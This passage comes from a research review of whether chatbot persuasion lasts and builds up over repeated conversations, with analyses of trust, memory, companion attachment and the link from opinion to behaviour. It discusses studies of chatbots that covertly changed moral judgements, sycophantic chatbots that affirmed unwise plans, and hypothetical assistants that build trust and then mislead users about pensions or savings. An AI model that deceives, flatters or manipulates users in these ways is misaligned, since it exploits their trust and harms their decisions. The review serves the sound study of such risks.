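The effects on opinions of politicians faded faster. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the pro-Trump chatbot shifted Harris voters by almost 4 points, and the pro-Harris one shifted Trump voters by about 2.3. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reasonably takes this as evidence that the shifts were not merely volatile, though a third of these effects is only about one point. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee asked how many participants had dropped out by then, because people willing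 to continue may also be easier for a chatbot to persuade.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) even reports an effect that grew. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgement, and four others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them rated the scenarios again.

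The growth disappears after subtracting the change in the control scenarios. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating on the nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the control scenarios also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. The difference between the two changes is 0.47 points at both times. That would still mean the whole effect lasted two weeks, which is surprising for a brief chat.

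The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so regression to the mean would move ratings in the same direction as persuasion. The control scenarios can't fully correct for this because their ratings started closer to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but with 47 people the result needs a larger replication.

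Finally, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried either to strengthen or to weaken their existing political views. It lowered their confidence in those views for up to 21 days but failed to raise it. Someone can become less confident in an opinion without changing it, so this result isn't directly comparable with the others.

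| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 14 to 16 days | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | 1 month | About 33% |
| Experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants | US policy | 5 weeks | 58% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% |
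| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policies | 10 months (median) | 14% |

### Why the results differ so much

Elapsed time explains why the ten-month figure is the lowest, but not the rest of the table. The conspiracy effect had not shrunk after two months, while the effects on policies and candidates had shrunk by two-fifths to two-thirds after only four or five weeks.

Differences between samples probably matter little, since every study in the table except the Hong Kong one used paid online panels. Dropout doesn't seem to explain the different results either. The conspiracy result held under a pessimistic assumption about the people who dropped out, and an optimistic assumption about the people missing from the ten-month follow-up raised retention only to 41%.

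That leaves the subject and the method. After a conversation about immigration, a participant keeps hearing about it from friends, newspapers and politicians, most of whom repeat what they said before. But few people will hear a new defence of the theory that the moon landings were faked. A claim that the chatbot has refuted with evidence may also stay refuted. Political opinions are tied to a person's party and other views too, which could reverse a change in a single opinion.

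However, the conspiracy studies also used a different kind of conversation. Participants wrote down their own reasons for believing the theory and the chatbot responded to those reasons, whereas the policy studies assigned people a position they may hardly have thought about. People easily change and forget opinions they make up on the spot. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the same people discuss both a conspiracy theory and a policy, with the same format and follow-up dates.

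The choice of question can also matter within one conversation. Teng and colleagues asked people how immoral an act was and how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot's overall effect on punishment was small at first and no longer detectable after two weeks, but the same people's moral judgements stayed where the chatbot had moved them. If Teng and colleagues had asked only about punishment, they would have reported that the effect faded.

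### Older media fade too

Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than ordinary social influence, because earlier research found that people stop conforming to a group's opinion after about three days. But this comparison is between different tasks in different experiments. The difference mostly disappears within the tuition experiment, where the teacher's video and the chatbot both kept a little under 60% of their effect after five weeks.

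In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, a campaign let the political scientists Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw randomise when and how heavily its television advertisements ran in different areas. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but only briefly. Campaigns have usually dealt with this by repeating their advertisements and running them late in the race. An AI system could do the same at much lower cost, provided that people keep talking to it.

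### Adding up weekly conversations

The simplest model of repetition assumes that every conversation has the same effect *d*, and that a share *r* of whatever has built up survives until the next one. Just after the second conversation, the total is *d* + *rd*. After *n* conversations it is:

total = d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

As *n* grows, rⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches d ÷ (1 − r). If half of the effect carries over from one conversation to the next, the total can never exceed twice the effect of one conversation. If 90% carries over, the limit is ten times the effect of one conversation.

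If the effect of a conversation loses the same fraction every week (exponential decay) and 14% is left after ten months, or about 43 weeks, then the share that survives each week is the 43rd root of 0.14, or about 0.955. With weekly conversations, the total effect would approach a limit of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.955), or about 22 times the effect of one conversation. So an effect that has nearly gone after ten months could, in principle, build up to many times the effect of one conversation. The uncertainty is large, because ten-month retention of 3% would give a limit of about 13 times, and retention of 26% a limit of about 32 times.

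At 12.9 points per conversation, though, 22 conversations' worth of effect would be more than 280 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who started at 40 would reach 100 by the sixth week, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong.

### Fast fading at first

Most of the loss seems to come in the first weeks, and what remains fades slowly. If the effect lost a steady 4.5% a week, 82% of it should be left after a month. The 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues found only 36% to 42% left, with a different model but with participants from the same UK panel. If the effect instead kept shrinking to 39% of its previous size every month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months, far below 14%.

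A rough model splits the effect into two parts, with 56% disappearing within a week and the other 44% fading by 2.6% a week. This leaves 39% of the effect after one month and 14% after ten months. The table shows the total effect just after the last conversation, as a multiple of the effect of a single conversation.

| Weekly conversations | Steady fading | Fast, then slow fading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
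| 4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 26 | 15.6 | 8.9 |
| 52 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| Limit | 22 | 17 |

Fast early fading lowers the limit only from 22 to 17, but it greatly slows the build-up. After eight weeks the total is a little over half of what steady fading predicts, so a study of a month or two would capture only a small part of any long-run build-up. But even 3.8 times 12.9 points is 49 points, which is hard to believe.

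### Other limits on build-up

The top of the scale also limits how far opinions can move. Suppose each conversation closes a fixed fraction of the distance between a person's opinion and the top of the scale. For someone who starts at 40, a first effect of 12.9 points closes 21.5% of that distance. If 0.955 of the effect remains after each week, that person would level off about 52 points above their starting point, which is four conversations' worth instead of 22. That would still take them from mild opposition to near-total support, so the simple model must be missing something besides this limit.

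The chatbot also runs out of new claims to make. If the AI's advantage comes from supplying about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, ten conversations on one policy would take about 370 different claims. Few policy questions have that many good arguments on one side. If each conversation is 70% as effective as the one before, the total effect can't exceed 3.3 times the first, even if nobody forgets anything. With steady fading, the total would peak at about 2.5 times the first effect after seven weeks and then decline, because new conversations would no longer replace what people forget.

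Resistance could grow too. A user who notices that an assistant keeps returning to the same position may start to discount what it says about the subject. This would be more likely if the assistant were blunt than if it varied its approach.

A correction can more than undo the effect of a misleading conversation, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. In the simple model, if a person hears opposite sides in alternate weeks and each side is equally persuasive, their opinion just swings back and forth by about half the effect of one conversation. A large build-up requires sustained influence in one direction with little opposition. Election campaigns rarely achieve that because their opponents advertise too. An assistant with a consistent slant could achieve it on subjects that its users discuss with nobody else.

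The simple model could also underestimate how much the effects build up. Hearing a claim several times can make it seem truer (the illusory truth effect). Repetition also helps people remember arguments, which would raise *r* over time. When *r* is close to 1, even a small increase can raise the limit a lot, as going from 0.955 to 0.98 more than doubles it, from 22 to 50. The model also assumes that each conversation is a new attempt by an equally trusted speaker to change the same opinion, but trust may grow over months of use.

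The experiment in which GPT-4 weakened people's confidence but couldn't strengthen it gives a hint about users whose assistant always agrees with them. The simple model multiplies the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations, so if agreement doesn't make people more certain in one conversation, it shouldn't in a hundred. The delusions that some heavy users have developed suggest that this prediction is wrong for at least a few people.

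### What studies with several sessions can show

Only experiments with repeated conversations can settle how far the effects add up, and few such experiments exist. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants averaged about four conversations each, but within a study each conversation was about a different policy. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the effects of repeated conversations compound as a question for future research. The eight-week experiment with a covertly arguing chatbot lasted long enough for some build-up, but it did not control how often participants heard the arguments.

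Talk2AI, a dataset by Carrillo and colleagues, comes closer to the right schedule. Each participant had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same subject (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

Every participant talked to an AI about their assigned subject, so there is no comparison group that went four weeks without those conversations. Suppose average conviction fell from 80 in the first week to 70 in the fourth. The conversations could have caused the drop, but so could the news, the tedium of defending the same view four times, or the weekly requirement to write at least 50 words about it.

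The ratings make the problem worse because participants judged for themselves how much their opinion had changed, and Jordan and colleagues found in their survey experiments that people are often wrong about this. The ratings also don't record the direction of the change, so two people whose opinions moved in opposite directions could both answer 30. The models also had no position to argue for. They had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message and never to let the participant change the subject. Cards on the screen encouraged participants to challenge the AI, which may have made them more resistant than ordinary users.

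Carrillo and colleagues assigned participants to the four models at random, so the dataset can support a comparison between the models. If people who talked to one model reported steadily more change each week than people who talked to another, the model would be a plausible cause, as long as similar people dropped out of both groups. That condition needs checking because only 29% of those who registered made it into the final data. The transcripts could also show whether the models repeated themselves in later weeks, which would be useful evidence of how quickly they run out of arguments.

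*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports a sign that the effects build up. Its 120 participants completed twelve tasks with a mix of neutral AI replies and manipulative ones that used tactics such as false urgency or appeals to authority. The researchers measured the effects immediately, after a day and after a week. People exposed to three or more manipulative interactions had a 28% lower rate of recovery on average. In the simple model, *r* would increase with repetition.

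This is weak evidence. The recovery rate comes from a mathematical model that borrows its structure from epidemiology, not from observing how much of an effect has disappeared. After neutral replies, the model gives a recovery rate of 0.68 and a persistence score of 0.32 a week later, although there was no manipulation to recover from, so the scores can't measure only the lasting effect of manipulation.

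A better experiment would not be hard to run. One group could have four weekly persuasive conversations about a policy, while another has three neutral conversations and then one persuasive one. Everyone would rate the policy after the fourth. Since both groups would have spent the same time with the chatbot and just heard an argument, a difference between them would show what the three earlier arguments had added. If the effects add up and fade quickly at first, then slowly, the first group should move 2.2 times as far as the second. With an effect of 12.9 points per conversation and an SD of 25, about 41 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. If saturation and stale arguments reduced the ratio to 1.3, the experiment would need about 650 people per group, still far fewer than the largest one-session studies have recruited.

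## What do relationship, trust and memory add?

The simple model of repeated conversations assumes that people trust a chatbot as much in the fiftieth conversation as in the first. Unlike a participant in a short study, a regular user has a history with the chatbot, has some trust in it because it has been useful, and may want to keep the relationship. The chatbot may also store facts about the user. Each of these differences could raise or lower the chatbot's influence.

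| What a stranger lacks | How it could raise influence | How it could lower influence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared history | The user feels known and is less on guard | The novelty wears off and the user learns the chatbot's habits |
| Stored facts | The chatbot can pick the argument and the moment that suit this user | Personal remarks can seem intrusive, and old facts can be wrong |
| Trust earned by usefulness | The user stops checking what it says | The user has seen its mistakes |
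| A wish to keep the relationship | The user avoids disagreeing and goes along with requests | A user who suspects a hidden motive feels betrayed and leaves |

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that research on manipulative chatbots has focused on what is visible within one session, and that subtler persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect. This is a good reason to run longer studies, but it isn't evidence of what they will find.

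### Trust after repeated errors

Jones and colleagues tested earned trust most directly. Each participant discussed five reasoning questions, one at a time, with a model that could refer back to the earlier conversations. In the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

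The table shows how many people adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation was about a question they felt unsure about. In the third, the model argued for the wrong answer to a question they had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
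|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% is not significant). In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but they still followed its advice.

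Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. If so, short studies would miss little by testing a model that participants have no history with. But when participants felt unsure, about 90% of them adopted the model's answer even without feedback, so trust could hardly have raised that figure. Earned trust seems to have mattered in both directions in the third experiment, which assigned feedback at random. Feedback raised the reliable model's success by 29 points and lowered the unreliable model's by 27.

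In a fourth experiment, with Prolific members, a perfect record also raised GPT-5's success, from 74% to 90%, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The same record raised human advisers' success only from 50% to 51%, perhaps because they were worse at explaining the right answers.

The 67% is the most worrying figure for manipulation. The model gave four answers that feedback confirmed were correct, then talked two-thirds of people out of a correct answer they were nearly certain of. An assistant could build a similar record on recipes and computer code, where mistakes show up quickly, and then mislead the same user about a pension, where errors may take decades to appear. The experiments don't show whether trust carries over like this, because all five conversations involved the same kind of question.

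Users can notice a chatbot's errors without recognizing manipulation. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback thought the always-wrong model was about as likely to be mistaken (5.7 out of 7) as to have instructions to mislead them (5.9). A user who mistakes deception for honest error may double-check the facts but keep trusting the chatbot's intentions.

The five conversations in this experiment averaged 1.2 minutes each and took place in one sitting. The experiment tested the effect of a track record, but not of any attachment that might develop over weeks.

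### Three or four weeks with the same chatbot

Four randomised trials have followed people for that long. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied ChatGPT's voice and the topic of conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a model tried to befriend its user. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested a sycophantic chatbot, which affirms whatever the user thinks.

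| Trial | People | Contact | What the researchers randomised | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text or one of two voice styles; free, personal or non-personal topics | Loneliness, socialising, dependence |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Five levels of friendliness; emotional or political topics; memory or none | Liking, attachment, wellbeing |
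| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Replika or word games | Loneliness, social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Preferred source of advice, social satisfaction |

None of these outcomes shows whether a chatbot moved people toward a belief or choice it was pushing. Drawing conclusions about manipulation from them requires assuming that attached or dependent users are also easier to manipulate.

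The trials show that a chatbot's manner can produce some attachment. Kirk and colleagues varied a model's friendliness with a steering vector, an adjustment to its internal activity that can be turned up or down. The friendliest version was warm and claimed to have feelings and experiences, while the least friendly was cold and formal. Participants who talked to friendlier versions felt more understood (by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale) and sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6.0 points). Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, and the friendliest version put some people off.

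At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds were twice as high as in a separate group that had talked to the AI only once, which implies that roughly 28% of that group said goodbye. Some of the 44% were probably just being polite, but politeness alone would explain the gap only if repeated conversations made people more polite. However, the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random.

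Shared history also made the friendly model less exciting. Participants found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. In every condition, participants felt less understood as the month went on. They also became sadder about parting, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People can apparently become more reluctant to lose a chatbot while enjoying it less, and a single-session study would not detect either change.

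The trials found few effects on wellbeing. Four weeks with a friendlier model made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, and Replika had no significant overall effect on social health compared with word games. The Replika trial, by Guingrich and Graziano, had about 90 people per group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, unless adjusting for earlier answers made the comparison more precise. In the same trial, people who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it this way reported a greater impact on their relationships. Since the trial didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, this could reflect differences between people rather than an effect of the chatbot.

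Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. When the analysis held time constant, people who used the voice versions were slightly less lonely and dependent than people who used text. The voices also made people talk longer (6.2 minutes a day with the more expressive voice, 4.4 with text), and holding time constant leaves out any harm caused by that extra talking.

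### From attachment to influence

People can evidently feel closer to a chatbot without becoming much more inclined to do what it suggests. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier models raised reliance by only 2.7 points, about a quarter of the increase in feeling understood. The reliance measure combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI and having used its information or advice that week. Participants also found the friendlier models no more helpful.

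Sycophancy had a clearer effect on advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss unwise things they were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family, narrowing the gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral group. But their intentions to act did not strengthen over the twelve conversations. Of the ratings taken each session, only their sense that the chatbot understood them increased.

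In Kirk and colleagues' tests of their model, making it friendlier also made it much more sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot can do harm without changing anyone's mind, for example by agreeing with an unwise plan. It may be less useful for moving people toward a new position, since it would have to start disagreeing with them. A close relationship with such a chatbot could mainly entrench what the user already wants, unless its owner changes how it behaves once the user is attached.

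The direct evidence linking closeness to compliance is weak. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people who felt one point closer to a chatbot gave €1.00 more to its charity. Generous people may feel closer to a chatbot that talks about a good cause, so the closeness may not have caused the larger donations. The participants also had no long relationship with the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues collected much better data. Half of their participants debated UK policies with an AI that argued in favour, and rated their support for each policy before and after the conversation. Each week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers randomised the AI's friendliness and memory, so these data could be used to test whether either increases persuasion and whether any difference grows over the month. They left the results on influence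 to a separate paper. We would learn more about manipulation from those results, even if they were null, than from another finding about loneliness.

### What stored facts change

Personal information barely increased persuasion in the largest single-session experiment by Hackenburg's team, but that information, an initial opinion rating and a few reasons for it, revealed little about each participant. After a year of conversations, a system might have learned that a user dreads disappointing their father, makes impulsive purchases after midnight and has just lost their job. That would help it choose when to make a suggestion as well as how to phrase it.

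The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gave the model summaries of all its earlier conversations with half of the participants. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among participants whose model had no summaries. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or on their wellbeing. It shifted their view of the AI from tool toward friend by 3.0 points, while making the model friendlier shifted it by 14.5. Among models without memory, participants also rated the friendlier ones' memory 13.2 points higher. A warm manner may therefore produce much of the feeling of being known, even when the system has no record of earlier conversations.

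*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying memory and then measuring compliance. In the study, 992 Prolific members talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information.

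After the fifth conversation, participants had to find unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Those whose chatbot had remembered them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation, and the margin of error makes an increase of more than about 0.2 SD unlikely. They did accept more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average, but with so many outcomes measured, this difference could easily be due to chance, and accepting a good suggestion is hardly a sign of manipulation. Knowing someone's personal history was also of little use for this task.

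After the first conversation, both personalised groups (memory and questionnaire) were less receptive to the chatbot's advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them too soon. However, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. It had the same instructions on how to personalise its replies as the questionnaire group's chatbot, so those instructions may have put people off more than the personal facts did. By the fifth day, the gap between the questionnaire group and the control group had roughly halved.

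Receptiveness to advice rose in all three groups over the five days, by about 0.3 SD in total (measured against the variation within participants). This is the best evidence in these trials that familiarity itself increases influence, but it conflicts with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that intentions to act stayed flat. The topic also changed each day, so if everyone had the topics in the same order, the rise may instead have come from later topics producing more usable advice. No participant had a new chatbot on the fifth day, a comparison that would have separated the two explanations.

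Memory may matter more for what people reveal. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the two groups described their conversations as equally intimate. If this holds over months, users could give a system much more personal information that it could later use to persuade them, without feeling that they had become more open.

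Long use can also make people say less. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people spent two weeks using a companion that remembered earlier sessions. Their opening accounts of what was on their minds got 3.4% shorter each day, and more than a third shorter overall, while their ratings of the companion's helpfulness rose slightly. They may have written less because they trusted it to fill in the background, or because they were tired of typing.

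### Chosen companions and assigned ones

Participants in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers assigned and paid them to. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, they had to talk for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.3, with the text group averaging less than five, so they were mostly doing a task. The daily conversations in the trials by Fang, Kirk and Guingrich totalled between about two and four hours per person. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour a day would reach that within four days. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk differently when they know researchers are recording them.

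People who choose a companion can also pick one that suits them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, and were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A trial that assigns chatbots at random gives many people a style they would have abandoned, so it could make relationships look weaker than they are among people who choose their own chatbot.

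Someone who finds an AI companion dull after two weeks will normally delete it, but a paid trial participant has a reason to keep using it. The decline in enjoyment that Kirk and colleagues found may therefore be a poor guide to people who have used a companion for two years, because most of those who stopped enjoying theirs will have quit.

As with psychosis, people who stay with a companion chatbot would probably differ from people who don't use one even if chatbots had no effect, so comparing the two groups could mislead us about what the relationship adds. Suppose companion users follow a chatbot's suggestion 60% of the time and non-users 40%. If the users would have followed it 55% of the time without ever having had a companion, the relationship added only 5 of the 20 points. An existing difference like this is quite plausible, because Guingrich and Graziano report that people who seek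 out companions cite loneliness and a desire to connect, and both might affect how someone responds to advice. In the survey that preceded Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have done so. Researchers who ignored general AI use could therefore mistake the effect of being comfortable with AI for the effect of having a relationship with it.

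Adjusting for loneliness and AI use would help, but it can't account for differences that nobody measured, such as a recent bereavement. Comparing the same people before and after they get a companion can also mislead, because many start at a bad time in their lives and some would have recovered anyway. Interviews show what the experience is like but can't separate the companion's effects from these other causes. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), about a third of users reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship, while others said they had become more confident with people.

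Researchers could measure what a relationship adds without assigning one, by recruiting people who already have an AI companion and randomising which chatbot gives them a piece of advice, such as which of two equally good charities to support. One group would hear it from their own companion, a second from an unfamiliar chatbot that had, with their permission, the companion's stored facts about them, and a third from an unfamiliar chatbot that knew nothing about them. The difference between the second and third groups would show the effect of the stored facts, and the difference between the first and second would show the effect of the relationship and the trust that came with it. If 65% of one group and 55% of another followed the advice, detecting the difference would take about 375 people per group.

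## Does a changed opinion lead to changed behaviour?

Someone may rate a charity 10 points higher after a conversation without giving it any money. Most persuasion experiments measure only such ratings, but harms such as losing savings to a fraud or voting on the basis of a lie require the person to act. Researchers can measure several outcomes that fall between a rating and an act in ordinary life.

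| Outcome | Example | Why it may not lead to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Agreeing more strongly that a charity does good work | The person doesn't care enough to do anything, or doesn't know what to do |
| Stated intention | Saying that they will donate | They forget, or only wanted to sound generous |
| Small act inside the study | Giving up part of a bonus | Outside the study it costs more, and nobody is waiting for an answer |
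| Act in ordinary life | Setting up a monthly payment from their own account | – |

For example, if a chatbot convinced 100 people that a charity deserved support, 50 might say they would give, 20 might give part of a bonus and three might set up a payment. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) therefore treats what people say they would do in an online experiment as a likely upper bound on what they actually do.

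Some people also have no way to act on a new belief. In experiments on US households, *Homeownership and Attention to Inflation* found that renters changed their inflation expectations a lot in response to new information but bought no more durable goods. Homeowners changed their expectations less but did buy more. Suppose expected inflation rises by 2 points among renters, who spend nothing extra, and by 1 point among homeowners, who spend $300 more per point. If the groups are the same size, average spending rises by $150. Multiplying the average change in belief (1.5 points) by the average response ($150 per point) gives $225, which is too high. Ratings could lead us to overestimate chatbots' effect on behaviour in the same way if the people who are easiest to persuade are the least able to act.

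Behaviour can also change when opinions don't. A person who already admires a charity may never have given to it because nobody asked. A conversation that ends with a link to the charity's donation page could lead them to give without changing their opinion of it. A study that measured only opinions would not detect this effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured both attitudes and behaviour in their study of political actions. Conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the team found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. The two may still be related, since imprecise estimates can obscure a correlation. But conversations dense with information, which are the best at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A ranking of persuasion techniques based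 on opinion ratings may therefore hold across different groups of people and still be wrong about behaviour.

### Donations to Save the Children

In the last of four experiments comparing AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let 2,888 people donate any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 chatted with a professional canvasser, and 341 chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

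The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The median conversation lasted ten minutes.

| Comparison | Difference in average donation (pence) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and control | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
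| Canvassers and control | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI and canvassers | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The AI was thus about three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the AI's 14.7-pence lead, because the control group was too small to measure the canvassers' own effect precisely. With that lead, the ratio would be 2.3 if the canvassers' effect were 11.6 pence, and nearly 11 if it were 1.5 pence.

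The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Even if each of those extra donors had given the full pound, they would account for only 6.0 pence of the AI's 14.7 pence lead, so most of the lead came from larger donations. Participants rated the AI higher on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, especially on getting them to plan how they would act. But someone who has just given generously may rate everything about the conversation highly, so these ratings are weak evidence of which technique worked.

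A donation is better evidence than a rating, because participants who only want to please the researcher have to give up money to do it. The amount is small, though, since £1 is five minutes' pay at the study's rate of about £12 an hour. Participants had also only just received the bonus for taking part, and people may give that away more easily than money they had set aside for rent. AppcoUK's donors gave an average of £36.50 each, with no study bonus to give from. The experiment can't show whether an AI would also outdo canvassers at raising sums like that.

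About four and a half months later, the researchers invited participants back, gave them a new £1 bonus and let them choose again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation, and the AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0). This rules out the AI having kept much more than a third of its original lead, but a small effect could have remained undetected. If 14% of the AI's original effect had lasted, as with opinions after ten months, it would be only 3.0 pence. That is less than the 4.7-pence margin of error for the AI's effect in the original experiment, when everyone took part.

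The fading of persuasion also matters less for acts than for opinions. Save the Children keeps the first donation even if the donor later changes their mind. If a chatbot persuades someone to transfer their savings to a fraudster, they may see through the argument a week later and still not get the money back.

### New advice, same understanding

Behaviour can change while understanding hardly does, as in the household spending trial by Gorodnichenko and Heil, where an AI assistant mostly advised people to cut back. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups: one saw figures for past inflation, one talked with the AI, one did both and one did neither.

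Gorodnichenko and Heil wanted to measure pass-through, which is how strongly a change in someone's expectations changes their spending:

change in spending = pass-through × change in expected inflation

The researchers randomly assign both the figures, which shift expectations, and the conversation, which provides advice, so they can compare pass-through with and without the advice. Suppose the figures raise expected inflation by one point. People who had no conversation might plan to spend $40 more this month, before prices go up, while people who talked to the AI might plan to spend $10 less. The conversation would then have changed the pass-through from $40 to −$10 per point, even though both groups now expect the same inflation.

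The numbers are invented, but the advice did change how strongly people's inflation expectations affected both their planned and actual spending. The conversation did little to change people's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it or their understanding of economic concepts. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what inflation to expect but not how to respond to it.

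A persuasion study that asked these participants for their opinions on inflation before and after the conversation might have concluded that the AI had little influence. A manipulative assistant could likewise affect what a worried saver buys without convincing them of anything false about the economy, simply by telling them which product a worried saver should buy.

### Following advice about health, work and relationships

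In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied whether people follow more personal advice. They recruited 2,302 UK adults through Prolific. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

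This figure alone doesn't measure the effect of the conversation, because 59.5% of the control group, who received suggestions about hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference is 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Neither group shows what people with the same problem would have done without advice. Somebody who tells a chatbot that they sleep badly may already have decided to go to bed earlier. Participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is weak evidence against this explanation, since people are seldom surprised by their own plans.

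The answers are also self-reports, and some participants may have claimed to follow advice that they ignored. If a fifth of those who ignored the advice claimed to have followed it, the true shares would be 69.5% and 49.4%, and the difference would grow to 20 points. The difference would shrink if participants felt more pressure to report progress on a serious problem than on a hobby.

Giving the model participants' questionnaire answers and other personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a deployed assistant may know far more about its users, so the effect in deployment could be larger. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. This offers only limited protection against a manipulative model,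 which would try to justify its bad advice well.

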